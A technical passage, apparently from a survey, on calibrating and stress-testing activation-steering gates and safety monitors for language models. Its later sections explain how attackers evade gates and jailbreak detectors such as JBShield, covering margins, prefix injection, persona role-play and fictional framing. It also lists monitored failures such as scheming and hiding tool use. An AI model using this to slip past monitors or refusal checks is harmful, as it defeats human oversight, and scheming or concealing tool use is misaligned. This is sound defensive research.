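A developer can account for all of this without modelling the correlation. For each harmless answer in a calibration set, they record the highest score of any token, and they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima. The gate then fires at least once in about 1% of similar harmless answers. The calibration answers should be about as long as those the model gives in use. Repeated testing also gives the gate more chances to catch a harmful answer, so misses should be counted per answer too.

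### Resetting the threshold when the frequency is unknown

A developer who doesn't know how common the condition is can still limit the false-firing rate, because that requires only harmless examples. If a gate never fires on n harmless prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-firing rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 harmless prompts with no firings. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value requires roughly 100,000 prompts.

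Unlabelled prompts from real use are not a safe substitute, even if nearly all are harmless. If 1% of them contain the condition and the developer sets the gate to fire on the highest-scoring 0.1%, it will catch at most a tenth of those cases. People need to check the highest-scoring prompts first and remove any that contain the condition.

The frequency itself can be estimated from how often the gate fires. If f is the share of all prompts on which it fires, t its detection rate and q its false-firing rate, then

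π1 = (f − q) / (t − q)

With f = 3.1%, t = 90.7% and q = 2.2%, the formula gives an estimate of 1.0%. The estimate is very sensitive to q when the condition is rare. If q were 1.1%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and if q were 3.9%, it would be negative. CAST's test used 500 harmless prompts, which is too few to distinguish between these values of q. The formula also assumes that each class looks the same in use as it did in testing.

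Labelling prompts whose scores lie close to the threshold avoids estimating the frequency at all. At the best threshold, the probability that such a prompt contains the condition is

c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a missed firing is ten times as bad as a false one, the threshold should sit where 1/11, or about 9%, of nearby prompts meet the condition. If people find the condition in more than 9% of the prompts near the threshold, the developer should make the gate fire more readily. If they find it in fewer, the developer should make the gate stricter. With a sample of 200 prompts, a 9% share can be measured to within about 4 percentage points. This method works for CAST's cosine as well as for distances, as long as the condition becomes steadily more likely as the score moves towards firing.

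Missed firings are harder to measure. If 1% of prompts contain the condition and the gate detects 90.7% of them, only about one in 1,000 of the prompts on which it does not fire contains the condition. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 prompts that contain the condition, and finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 14,000. A developer can write or generate these prompts instead, provided they resemble the ones the gate will receive in use.

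## Does the gate still work on new kinds of input?

The error rates so far are for gates used on the same kinds of input they were fitted on. In practice, users change format, language and subject, so a gate fitted on short English questions may receive code or a conversation in Swahili. Such a distribution shift can move activations even when the condition hasn't changed, and any movement along the gate's direction changes the gate's score.

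### How a shift moves the score

A linear gate fires when wᵀ(h − m) > 0. If a new kind of input moves every activation by the same vector s, the score changes by wᵀs. Let D be the separation between the classes and t the change wᵀs, both measured in within-class standard deviations of the score. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance,

false-firing rate = Φ(−D/2 + t)

missed-firing rate = Φ(−D/2 − t)

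With D = 4, the false-firing and missed-firing rates are both 2.3% before the shift. The false-firing rate rises to 16% when t is 1, 50% when t is 2 and 84% when t is 3, while missed firings almost disappear. A shift in the opposite direction raises the missed-firing rate instead, and false firings almost disappear.

AUROC measured on the new inputs alone would not reveal this problem, because both classes move together and their ranking stays the same. A new threshold would fix it if the developer can tell which inputs need that threshold. But no threshold helps much if the difference between the classes points in another direction in the new data. For example, with spherical noise, new centroids 4 standard deviations apart and a cosine of 0.3 between w and the new difference, the separation along w falls to 1.2 standard deviations, and even the best threshold errs 27% of the time.

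Most possible shifts are nearly harmless in high dimensions. At d = 4,096, a shift of length 100 in a random direction typically moves an activation by only about 1.6 along w. Shifts that line up with w are dangerous, and a developer can introduce them by accident.

Suppose the harmful fitting prompts are all blunt commands and the harmless ones are all polite questions. The mean difference then has a content part and a format part. Let these be perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 4, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centroids are 5 apart, so the nearest-centroid gate has an error of 0.6% on prompts like those used for fitting. For harmless prompts written as blunt commands, however, the average score is

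(4² − 3²)/2 = 3.5

This is above zero, and the gate fires on 76% of them. It also misses 76% of harmful prompts written as polite questions. A gate that used only the content part would err 6.7% of the time regardless of format. But a developer who compared the two gates only on familiar data would choose the first, which does worse on new formats.

Weighting by the inverse covariance magnifies shifts along directions in which the fitting data vary little, such as the directions that encode language when every fitting prompt is in English. In the earlier example with centroids at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and covariance diag(9, 1), a shift of 1.5 in the low-variance second coordinate raises LDA's false-firing rate from 15% to 64%, and the nearest-centroid gate's from 26% to 44%. The same shift in the high-variance first coordinate raises LDA's rate only to 19%, but again raises the nearest-centroid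 gate's to 44%. LDA is therefore more robust than the nearest-centroid gate to kinds of variation that the fitting data contain, but less robust to kinds that they lack.

A gate based on Mahalanobis distance to one centroid is even more sensitive to new kinds of input. If one direction in the earlier single-centroid example (4,096 dimensions, 5% false-firing rate) has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, a shift of 2 along it adds 2²/0.01 = 400 to the squared distance and raises the false-firing rate to 99%. Shrinkage reduces this effect. With equal weight on the measured covariance and a spherical one, the same shift adds only about 8.

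### Fitted on averages, applied to single tokens

Some gates receive a new kind of input as soon as they are used, because their developers fit them on one activation per text, often an average over tokens, and then apply them to each token separately. DSAS works this way. Fereidouni and colleagues also apply CAST's gate at every generation step, although CAST's designers check the condition once per prompt.

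Single tokens vary more than averages. In the earlier example, where tokens from the same text had a correlation of 0.3, single tokens varied 1.8 times as much as averages over 100 tokens. A gate with a separation of 4 on averages would have a separation of 2.2 on single tokens, and its error would rise from 2.3% to 13%.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They had each model answer 50 questions about its own past mistakes, once under a system prompt that demanded honesty and once under one that demanded deflection. They averaged the activations over each answer, fitted a logistic classifier to the averages, and steered any token on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. Honest and dishonest answers remained separated in plots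 of single-token activations.

The gate was less reliable on neutral text. On Llama, tokens from ordinary instructions and exam questions fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the gate fired on text that had nothing to do with honesty. The classifier had been trained only on honest and dishonest answers, with no control set like the one in DSAS. The effect on capability depended on how the steering method moved the flagged tokens. One method moved them all to a fixed target far inside the honest region, which lowered Llama's scores on general benchmarks. The other reflected each token across the boundary, so tokens just past it barely moved, and this method preserved capability best.

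The same honesty vector also worked in settings far from its training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed target and to 75.5% with the reflection. On a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data, the score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the fixed target and to 74.6% with the reflection. These gains are better evidence for the push than for the gate, since a gate that fired on every token could also have produced them.

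### Earlier steering changes later decisions

Steering also moves the activations on which later gate decisions depend. Gates for different vectors can disturb each other in this way, as the results on jointly trained gates showed, and a single gate can disturb itself from one token to the next. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, describe the loop with a linear model. Let x(t) be how well the activation at token t aligns with the wanted behaviour, and let f(t) be 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it doesn't. Then

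x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + (1 − φ)·b + k·f(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level the model settles to without steering, and k is the effect of one push.

Suppose φ = 0.5, b = −1 and k = 2, with no noise, and a gate that fires whenever x is zero or less. On unsteered text x stays at −1, so the gate would fire at every token. With steering on, the gate settles into firing at every third token, because each push keeps x above zero for two tokens. A developer who measured the firing rate on unsteered text would overestimate the rate under steering by a factor of three.

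Eshraghi and colleagues built a gate whose firing probability rises with the current shortfall in alignment, multiplied by c₁, and with a running average of recent shortfalls, multiplied by c₂. Writing β for the weight of the newest token in that average, they prove that the expected alignment settles to a steady level if

0 ≤ φ − k·c₁ < 1 and k·c₂ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − k·c₁)/β

In the example, the first condition caps c₁ at 0.25. The proof covers the linear model with firing probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't guarantee stable behaviour in a real language model. The paper also reports tests of the gate on two models and three target behaviours. In these tests, the gate's base probability was set so that the actual share of tokens steered matched a fixed budget. This gate and a simpler one without memory, which steers the least-aligned tokens, changed behaviour more than the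 other gates with the same budget. The gate with memory did best when the budget was small.

### Probes that learned the form of harmful prompts

The example of blunt commands and polite questions resembles what happened to classifiers trained to detect harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, used as classifiers called probes, on the last-token activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets.

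They then trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless instructions, and tested on three other datasets: Dolly (harmless), HarmBench (harmful) and AdvBench (harmful). The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
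| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Wang and colleagues report a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points, although some drops on Dolly were as small as 4. Nearly all of the loss came from the gate failing to fire when it should have, and the largest models did no better than the small ones. The threshold was fixed, so it is unclear how much of the loss a new one could have recovered.

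Several further tests pointed to surface patterns as the cause:

- A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, so the datasets differ in wording alone.
- GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, turning a request for instructions to make a bomb into one about bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious.
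- When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions to change their structure as well, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as benign.
- On safe questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The comparison between the rewritten and paraphrased prompts is the most informative, because both sets are harmless and differ mainly in form. The paraphrased prompts may also reflect GPT-4o's style, which could resemble the harmless training data.

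These were trained probes, and centroid gates may not fail to the same degree. A trained probe can rely on a tiny format difference if it separates the training examples perfectly, while a mean difference weights each direction by how far apart the averages are. Centroid gates are still confounded, because class averages include every average difference between the two datasets and the calculation doesn't separate harmfulness from phrasing. CAST's condition vector avoids some of this if its harmful and harmless fitting prompts share a format, but a developer has to choose prompts that do.

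### A K-CAST gate that fired on 98% of tokens

Storing individual examples does not solve the problem either. In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Cho and Kweon (2026) applied K-CAST's vote among stored activations to a task about logical fallacies. They stored activations from short valid and invalid conclusions, which the classifier separated with a score of 0.88. They then used the vote to decide, at each token of a multiple-choice question, whether to steer.

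The gate fired on 98% of tokens, which made it equivalent to constant steering. Steering also made both models worse, reducing the probability margin in favour of the valid option from 3.96 to 0.74 points in Qwen3 8B and from 4.87 to 4.00 in Llama 2 7B.

Cho and Kweon blame the mismatch between isolated conclusions and the tokens of a longer task. This fits the theory, since the vote always picks a class, even when every stored example is far away. If the new tokens all lie to one side of the stored ones, the same class can win almost every vote.

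However, they did not isolate that cause. On a syllogism task where the fitting and test data matched, steering raised Qwen3's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of only one question out of 40. The gain came from removing a direction that encodes believability, so it isn't evidence that the gate worked. Their version of K-CAST also differs from the original, which votes once per argument and uses the result to choose the direction of the push.

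### Making probes generalise

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the activations instead of the classifier. They ended the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input and applied the probe at the instruction's last token. The model then answered as usual, without the instruction.

They used 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and tested each probe on a benchmark left out of its training data. Testing on left-out data matters because, they report, an earlier study by Fomin found that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on left-out datasets than on familiar ones, on a 100-point scale. This loss is large, but far smaller than the drops in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. The datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that badly placed thresholds cause part of the failure.

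The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On average, asking the model to classify inputs with meaningless labels helped about as much as naming the real ones, although the gate caught more malicious inputs with the real labels at a strict false-alarm limit. Individual results varied widely. On Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised AUROC on HarmBench from 81 to 91, while the instruction to read carefully lowered it on another benchmark from 83 to 63.

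In Gemma, the direction that separated malicious from benign inputs differed between datasets. Adding the instruction to the prompt aligned these directions, and AUROC on a held-out source rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Without the instruction, AUROC was already 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen. Changing the prompt is useful here because a new threshold cannot correct a difference in direction.

David and Fomin did not test centroid gates. The benefit might extend to them, because it comes from the activations and also appeared in probes that average over tokens. It would suit gates that decide once per prompt, since the instruction comes before the answer begins. Only the ranking improves, so the developer still has to set a threshold for inputs that may differ from the calibration data.

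### Withholding steering from unfamiliar prompts

Another approach is to accept that a gate's decisions are unreliable far from its fitting data and to check for distance separately. COBRAS, the steering method from Dalili and colleagues, does this with stored activations from desired and undesired answers:

1. For a new prompt, take the activation at the last token and compute a support score, which is high when stored examples of both classes lie at small angles to it. If only the nearest examples count, the score depends on the sum of the squared angles to the nearest desired and the nearest undesired example.
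2. Find r, the share of reference prompts from the target task that have better support than the new one.
3. Multiply the steering strength by g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)), where the developer chooses p.

With p = 0.7, steering runs at full strength unless the prompt has less support than 70% of the reference prompts. It runs at half strength when the prompt has less support than 85% of them (r = 0.85), and stops when the prompt has less support than all of them. The strength stays the same for the whole answer.

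Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler nearest-neighbour gate that works with other steering methods. It measures ρ, the angle between the prompt's activation and the 32nd-nearest undesired example, and sets

g = 1 / (1 + (ρ/ρ_ref)²⁰⁰)

where ρ_ref is the 98th percentile of the same measure among the undesired examples themselves. The exponent makes the gate almost hard. If ρ is 1% below ρ_ref, steering runs at 88% of full strength, and if it is 1% above, at 12%.

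The table shows results for four steering methods fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on Llama 3.1 8B. The TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. The columns for MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give accuracy in percent. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a constant mean-difference vector, while ODESteer and SphericalSteer adapt their updates to the current activation.

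| Method | TruthfulQA: no gate → gate | GSM8K: no gate → gate | MMLU: no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0 → 58.6 | 15.8 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 → 58.2 | 20.4 → 49.5 | 60.4 → 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 47.3 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 47.7 | 48.5 → 61.6 |

The unsteered model scored 43.0, 48.7 and 61.6. The gate therefore restored almost all the lost ability but lowered the target task score by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS's own gate, with p = 0.8, scored 64.8, 48.6 and 61.6, slightly better than the nearest-neighbour gate.

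COBRAS's support score separated GSM8K and MMLU prompts from TruthfulQA prompts with AUROCs of 0.98 and 1.00, but this test was made easier by the worked examples in the GSM8K and MMLU prompts, which the TruthfulQA prompts lacked. For two sets of factual questions that used the TruthfulQA instruction, the AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.90. At p = 0.7, these questions received 50% and 31% of full steering on average, compared with 7% for GSM8K and none for MMLU. A mathematics problem without worked examples might therefore receive more steering than the GSM8K result suggests, and a question that needs steering might not receive it because of its format.

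The nearest-neighbour gate was also very sensitive to its threshold. Raising the percentile from 98 to 99.5 improved COBRAS's TruthfulQA score on Llama from 65.5% to 69.2% but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Dalili and colleagues traced this to another mismatch between fitting and use. The stored activations came from questions followed by answers, but the gate runs on the prompt before the model has answered. The typical TruthfulQA prompt was therefore at the 96th percentile of the stored distances and the typical GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, so the threshold has to fall in the narrow range between them.

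On Mistral 7B, the default 98th percentile blocked most of the useful steering. The model scored 42.7% on TruthfulQA, only slightly above the unsteered 36.9%. The 99.5th percentile raised the score to 59.5% with no loss on GSM8K. COBRAS's own gate avoids the mismatch by calibrating on prompts. On Llama, GSM8K accuracy fell gradually from 49.7% to 43.6% as p rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Raising an alarm on unfamiliar conversations

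Monitors can use the same information in the opposite way. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliarity helps to catch harmful behaviour that was absent from a safety classifier's training data. They trained a guard model, a language model that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow dataset and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the dataset excluded.

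They combined the guard's score with two measures of unfamiliarity. One was the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's final-layer activations and those for safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, measured by a model trained on safe conversations. They weighted both measures as heavily as possible without losing recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The table gives the percentage of failures that each monitor caught, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

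| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

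The combination raised average recall by 7 percentage points, but no method in the study reached 20% recall on the two kinds of tool deception or on insecure code. Perplexity missed the tool deception because only a few tokens in each conversation were unusual, and they had little effect on the average over the whole conversation. More varied training data helped only in some cases. Adding one of the failures to the guard's training data sometimes improved detection of another, though perhaps only because the two were similar. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, Feng and colleagues compared one guard trained on six of the failures with six guards that were each trained with only one of them added. When the seventh failure was scheming or hidden tool use, the single guard caught many more cases of it than the six guards together. For most of the other failures, it caught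 about as many.

The drawback of adding the Mahalanobis distance to the guard was more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the detector cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

Low-variance directions may explain why so few examples were enough. Suppose the fitting data contain 40,000 conversations whose activations have a variance of 0.001 along the direction that encodes Swahili, and that Swahili shifts activations by 3 along it. This shift adds 9/0.001 = 9,000 to the squared distance. Adding twenty examples with that shift to the fitting data raises the variance to about 0.0055, so the same shift then adds only about 1,600.

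This repair requires someone to notice the false alarms and confirm that the inputs are harmless. It also doesn't settle which measure of unfamiliarity to use. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best detector for image classifiers depended on the geometry of the features and on how much the new images differed from the training images. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the difference was small, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as it grew. No similar comparison exists for steering gates, so a developer has to compare detectors on the model in use.

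### When unfamiliar should mean off

The two designs respond differently to unfamiliar inputs because their errors have different costs. Far from the fitting data, a gate's score contains little information about the condition, so the decision depends mainly on how common the condition is there and what each mistake costs. By the rule from the previous section, acting is worthwhile when

π1·c_M > π0·c_F

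Suppose 1% of unfamiliar inputs meet the condition, and a needless action counts as 1 unit of harm. If a missed case is 10 times as bad, the expected harm per input is 0.1 for doing nothing and 0.99 for acting, so the system should do nothing. If a missed case is 1,000 times as bad, the expected harm of doing nothing rises to 10, so the system should act.

COBRAS belongs to the first case. Its steering is meant to make factual answers more truthful, which mathematics problems rarely need, and applying it to GSM8K cut accuracy from 48.7% to 1.3%. Switching the steering off leaves the ordinary model, whose performance the developer already knows. A monitor for scheming or jailbreaks belongs to the second case, because a missed failure may be serious, while an alarm that only sends a conversation for review does not change the answer.

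A refusal gate such as CAST's falls between them. Steering protects against harm, but firing on a harmless prompt denies the user an answer, and treating every unfamiliar prompt as harmful could make the model refuse nearly every prompt in Swahili. The developer can instead leave steering off for unfamiliar prompts and send them to a second check before the user sees an answer.

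## Can a distance gate withstand inputs designed to defeat it?

A gate's error rate is an average over inputs that nobody chose with the gate in mind. A user who wants a harmful answer can try many wordings and keep one on which the gate fails. Such a user is deliberately searching for the kind of activation shifts that the previous section treated as accidental.

A gate that is very accurate on ordinary inputs can still be defeated by a small change aimed at its boundary. In the earlier example, the centroids differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent coordinates, and the nearest-centroid gate errs on 0.07% of ordinary inputs. Its boundary is 3.2 standard deviations from each centroid, while a typical activation is about 64 from its own centroid. As with accidental shifts, a change of length 3.2 in a random direction almost never alters the decision. A change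 of the same length aimed straight at the boundary moves a centroid onto it, yet alters each coordinate by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Ordinary test inputs almost never contain a change aimed so directly at the boundary.

### The smallest change that crosses a linear gate

Suppose a gate fires when wᵀh + b > 0. Adding a change r to the activation adds wᵀr to the score, so the activation reaches the boundary when

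wᵀr = −(wᵀh + b)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |wᵀr| is at most ‖w‖·‖r‖. The change must therefore satisfy

‖r‖ ≥ |wᵀh + b| / ‖w‖

A change parallel to w achieves this minimum, which is the activation's distance from the boundary, or its margin.

In the two-dimensional example with δ = (2, 2) and Σ = diag(9, 1), the nearest-centroid gate has w = (2, 2) and b = −4, so its margin at the centroid μ1 = (2, 2) is 4/2.83 = 1.41. LDA has w = (2/9, 2) and b = −2.22, which gives a margin of 2.22/2.01 = 1.10. LDA makes fewer errors on ordinary inputs (15% against 26%), but its boundary is 22% closer to the centroids.

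No boundary through the midpoint leaves them more room than the nearest-centroid one. For any such boundary, both centroids have a margin of

|wᵀδ| / (2‖w‖) ≤ ‖δ‖/2

again by Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality only when w is parallel to δ. Moving the boundary off the midpoint gives one centroid more room and the other less. Curving it does not help either. The straight line between the centroids has length ‖δ‖ and must cross the boundary somewhere, so at least one centroid is within ‖δ‖/2 of it.

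If another gate also puts its boundary at the midpoint between the centroids, its margin is the nearest-centroid margin multiplied by the cosine between its direction w and the mean difference δ. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, that cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 for the directions that detected the condition best. Gates along those directions would detect the condition much better than the nearest-centroid gate on ordinary inputs, but the centroids would be less than half as far from the boundary.

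### Trading accuracy for margin

A larger margin at the centroid does not guarantee fewer errors under attack, because many activations start closer to the boundary than the centroid does. Suppose an attacker can move any activation by up to ε in any direction. The score can then fall by as much as ε‖w‖, and for Gaussian classes the missed-firing rate becomes

Φ( −(wᵀδ/2 − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) )

The table applies this formula to the same example. The middle gate uses w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ with λ = 5, the average variance per dimension.

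| Largest change ε | Nearest centroid | Shrunk covariance | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 19% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| 0.83 | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| 1 | 43% | 42% | 46% |

LDA loses accuracy fastest as ε grows, but it does worse than the nearest-centroid gate only once both miss about 40% of true cases, which is too many for either to be much use.

For each ε below ‖δ‖/2, the direction with the lowest missed-firing rate has the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. The best λ is zero without an attacker and grows with ε. Shrinkage produces the same family of directions, so a developer who shrinks the covariance because examples are scarce also gains some margin against attacks.

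All of this measures the attacker's effort by Euclidean length. If text can move activations more easily in directions where they already vary a lot, √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r) is a better measure. The smallest change that crosses the gate is then

|wᵀh + b| / √(wᵀΣw)

By this measure, LDA has the largest margin of any midpoint gate. In the example, its margin is 1.05, compared with 0.63 for the nearest-centroid gate. Which gate is harder to evade therefore depends on which changes an attacker can produce.

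A small change in an activation can also be enough to defeat a threshold on the distance to one centroid. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, the threshold for a 5% false-firing rate is a radius of about 65.2. An activation 70 from the centroid is very unlikely to occur by chance, since its squared distance is almost nine standard deviations above the average. Yet it only has to move about 4.8 closer to the centroid to fall within the threshold, where the gate doesn't fire.

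### What the geometry leaves out

Users can change a model's input text, but they cannot add a vector of their choice to its activations. Changing one word moves the activation in many directions at once. The margin formula gives the smallest change in activation that would defeat the gate, but there may be no wording that produces it. A single word may also move the activation much further than the margin.

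The altered prompt must also still achieve its purpose. If the gate relies on the same information that the model uses to understand the request, hiding that information may prevent the model from giving a useful answer. But if the gate relies on the form of the prompt, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did, rewording can defeat the gate without changing the request. Only tests on real inputs can show which case applies, and those tests must include attempts to defeat the gate by people who know how it works.

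### How Mahalanobis detectors for images fared

The longest record of such tests is for image classifiers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the detector that Müller and Hein later analysed. The original version uses a logistic classifier to combine the Mahalanobis distances from several layers. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its AUROC was 0.92 to 1.00 against four kinds of altered image.

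Those images were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. The researchers also tested noise-like images made with knowledge of the detector. The detector still distinguished them from real photographs better than the alternatives did, and the researchers concluded that it was robust. But these images are a narrow test, because an attacker would usually want to disguise a meaningful image.

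In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test. They altered each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, too little to change what the image shows. With full knowledge of the detector, they chose alterations that made unfamiliar images look familiar to it or familiar images look unfamiliar. The table shows the Mahalanobis detector's results, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. "Passed" is the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

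| Familiar images | Passed, unaltered | Passed, altered | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1.3 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.0 | 89.8 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.8 | 95.8 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. The best result on unaltered images, 1.3% for traffic signs, did not predict the worst result on altered images.

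A detector based on the classifier's confidence instead of distance had the same weakness. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.92 to 0.10. Retraining the network on altered images, both familiar and unfamiliar, raised it back to 0.91, but on CIFAR-100 the AUROC after retraining was only 0.61. Retraining also changes the network's weights, which activation steering leaves unchanged.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, but the classifier kept its original label with full confidence. Confidence-based detectors flagged none of these images, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. When Borji adapted the attack to the Mahalanobis detector, the images evaded it too, and the classifier still kept the original label.

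### Representation Trajectory Verification

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) note that informed attackers have also evaded detectors that use a language model's raw activations. They retested JBShield, a jailbreak defence that flags a prompt only if its scores for toxicity and signs of a jailbreak both pass their thresholds. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In the retest, up to 53.4% of prompts designed with knowledge of the rule succeeded against the detector, and up to 30.7% succeeded against the version that also steers the model when it flags a prompt.

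They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, for Llama 3 8B:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, compute a refusal direction from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.
2. For a new prompt, take the cosine between each layer's direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers.
3. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from these 15 numbers to the centroid for harmless prompts and to the centroid for harmful prompts. Each class has its own Ledoit–Wolf covariance, fitted on 100 prompts.
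4. Flag the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the fitting prompts' scores.

The detector flags prompts that resemble neither class. An ordinary harmful prompt lies close to the harmful centroid, so the detector passes it to the model, which is expected to refuse it. With only 15 dimensions, fitting the detector on twenty prompts per class was enough to detect all the prompts designed against JBShield, while fitting it on ten per class detected 79%.

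With 100 prompts per class, the detector's AUROC on the 164 prompts designed against JBShield was 0.99. It caught all of them at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and 81% of them at 1%. These prompts were not designed to evade the new detector, and Derya and Sunar had chosen its features after studying prompts of the same kind. Across nine standard jailbreak families of 50 prompts each, the detector caught every prompt in five families but only 72% and 58% in two families of natural-sounding prompts.

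Derya and Sunar then tested attackers who knew the features, the fitted averages and covariances, and the threshold. At most 7% of these attacks succeeded, and they took about 13 times as many search steps as the attacks on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute the difficulty to a conflict between weakening the model's refusal and matching the pattern of a harmless prompt across layers and positions.

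The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Seven successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%, and all the tests used one model. Harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, so the two aims may not conflict. The test's printed formula also appears to contain a sign error, which would reward prompts for looking less like harmless ones. If the experiment used that formula, the 7% understates what an informed attacker could achieve.

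The test also doesn't show that the robustness came from using several layers. Against the prompts designed for JBShield, layer 18 alone had an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.995 for all three layers together. Derya and Sunar did not repeat the informed attack on a single-layer version.

### Gated refusal steering under attack

A gate can detect a hostile prompt, but the steering it triggers may still fail to prevent a harmful answer. Bosco and Srinivasan tested both detection and steering, mainly on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model that carries context in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Their gate is a trained linear probe, so the margin formula applies to it, although it does not measure distances to centroids. When the gate fires, they steer the whole answer along a mean-difference refusal direction.

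The table gives the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak, each tested with 200 harmful prompts, and the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Measure | No defence | Steering every prompt | Gated steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Persona role-play | 81.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 100 |
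| Harmless prompts refused | 12.0 | 86.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The gate removed all the extra refusals of harmless prompts without letting more attacks through. Persona role-play still succeeded 30% of the time, and on Mistral 7B gated steering did not reduce its success. On Falcon-Mamba, steering every prompt left the same 30%, so the weak point there was probably the steering, not the gate. Adding a second steering direction against the persona lowered the success rate to 17.5%, but did not work on the other two architectures tested.

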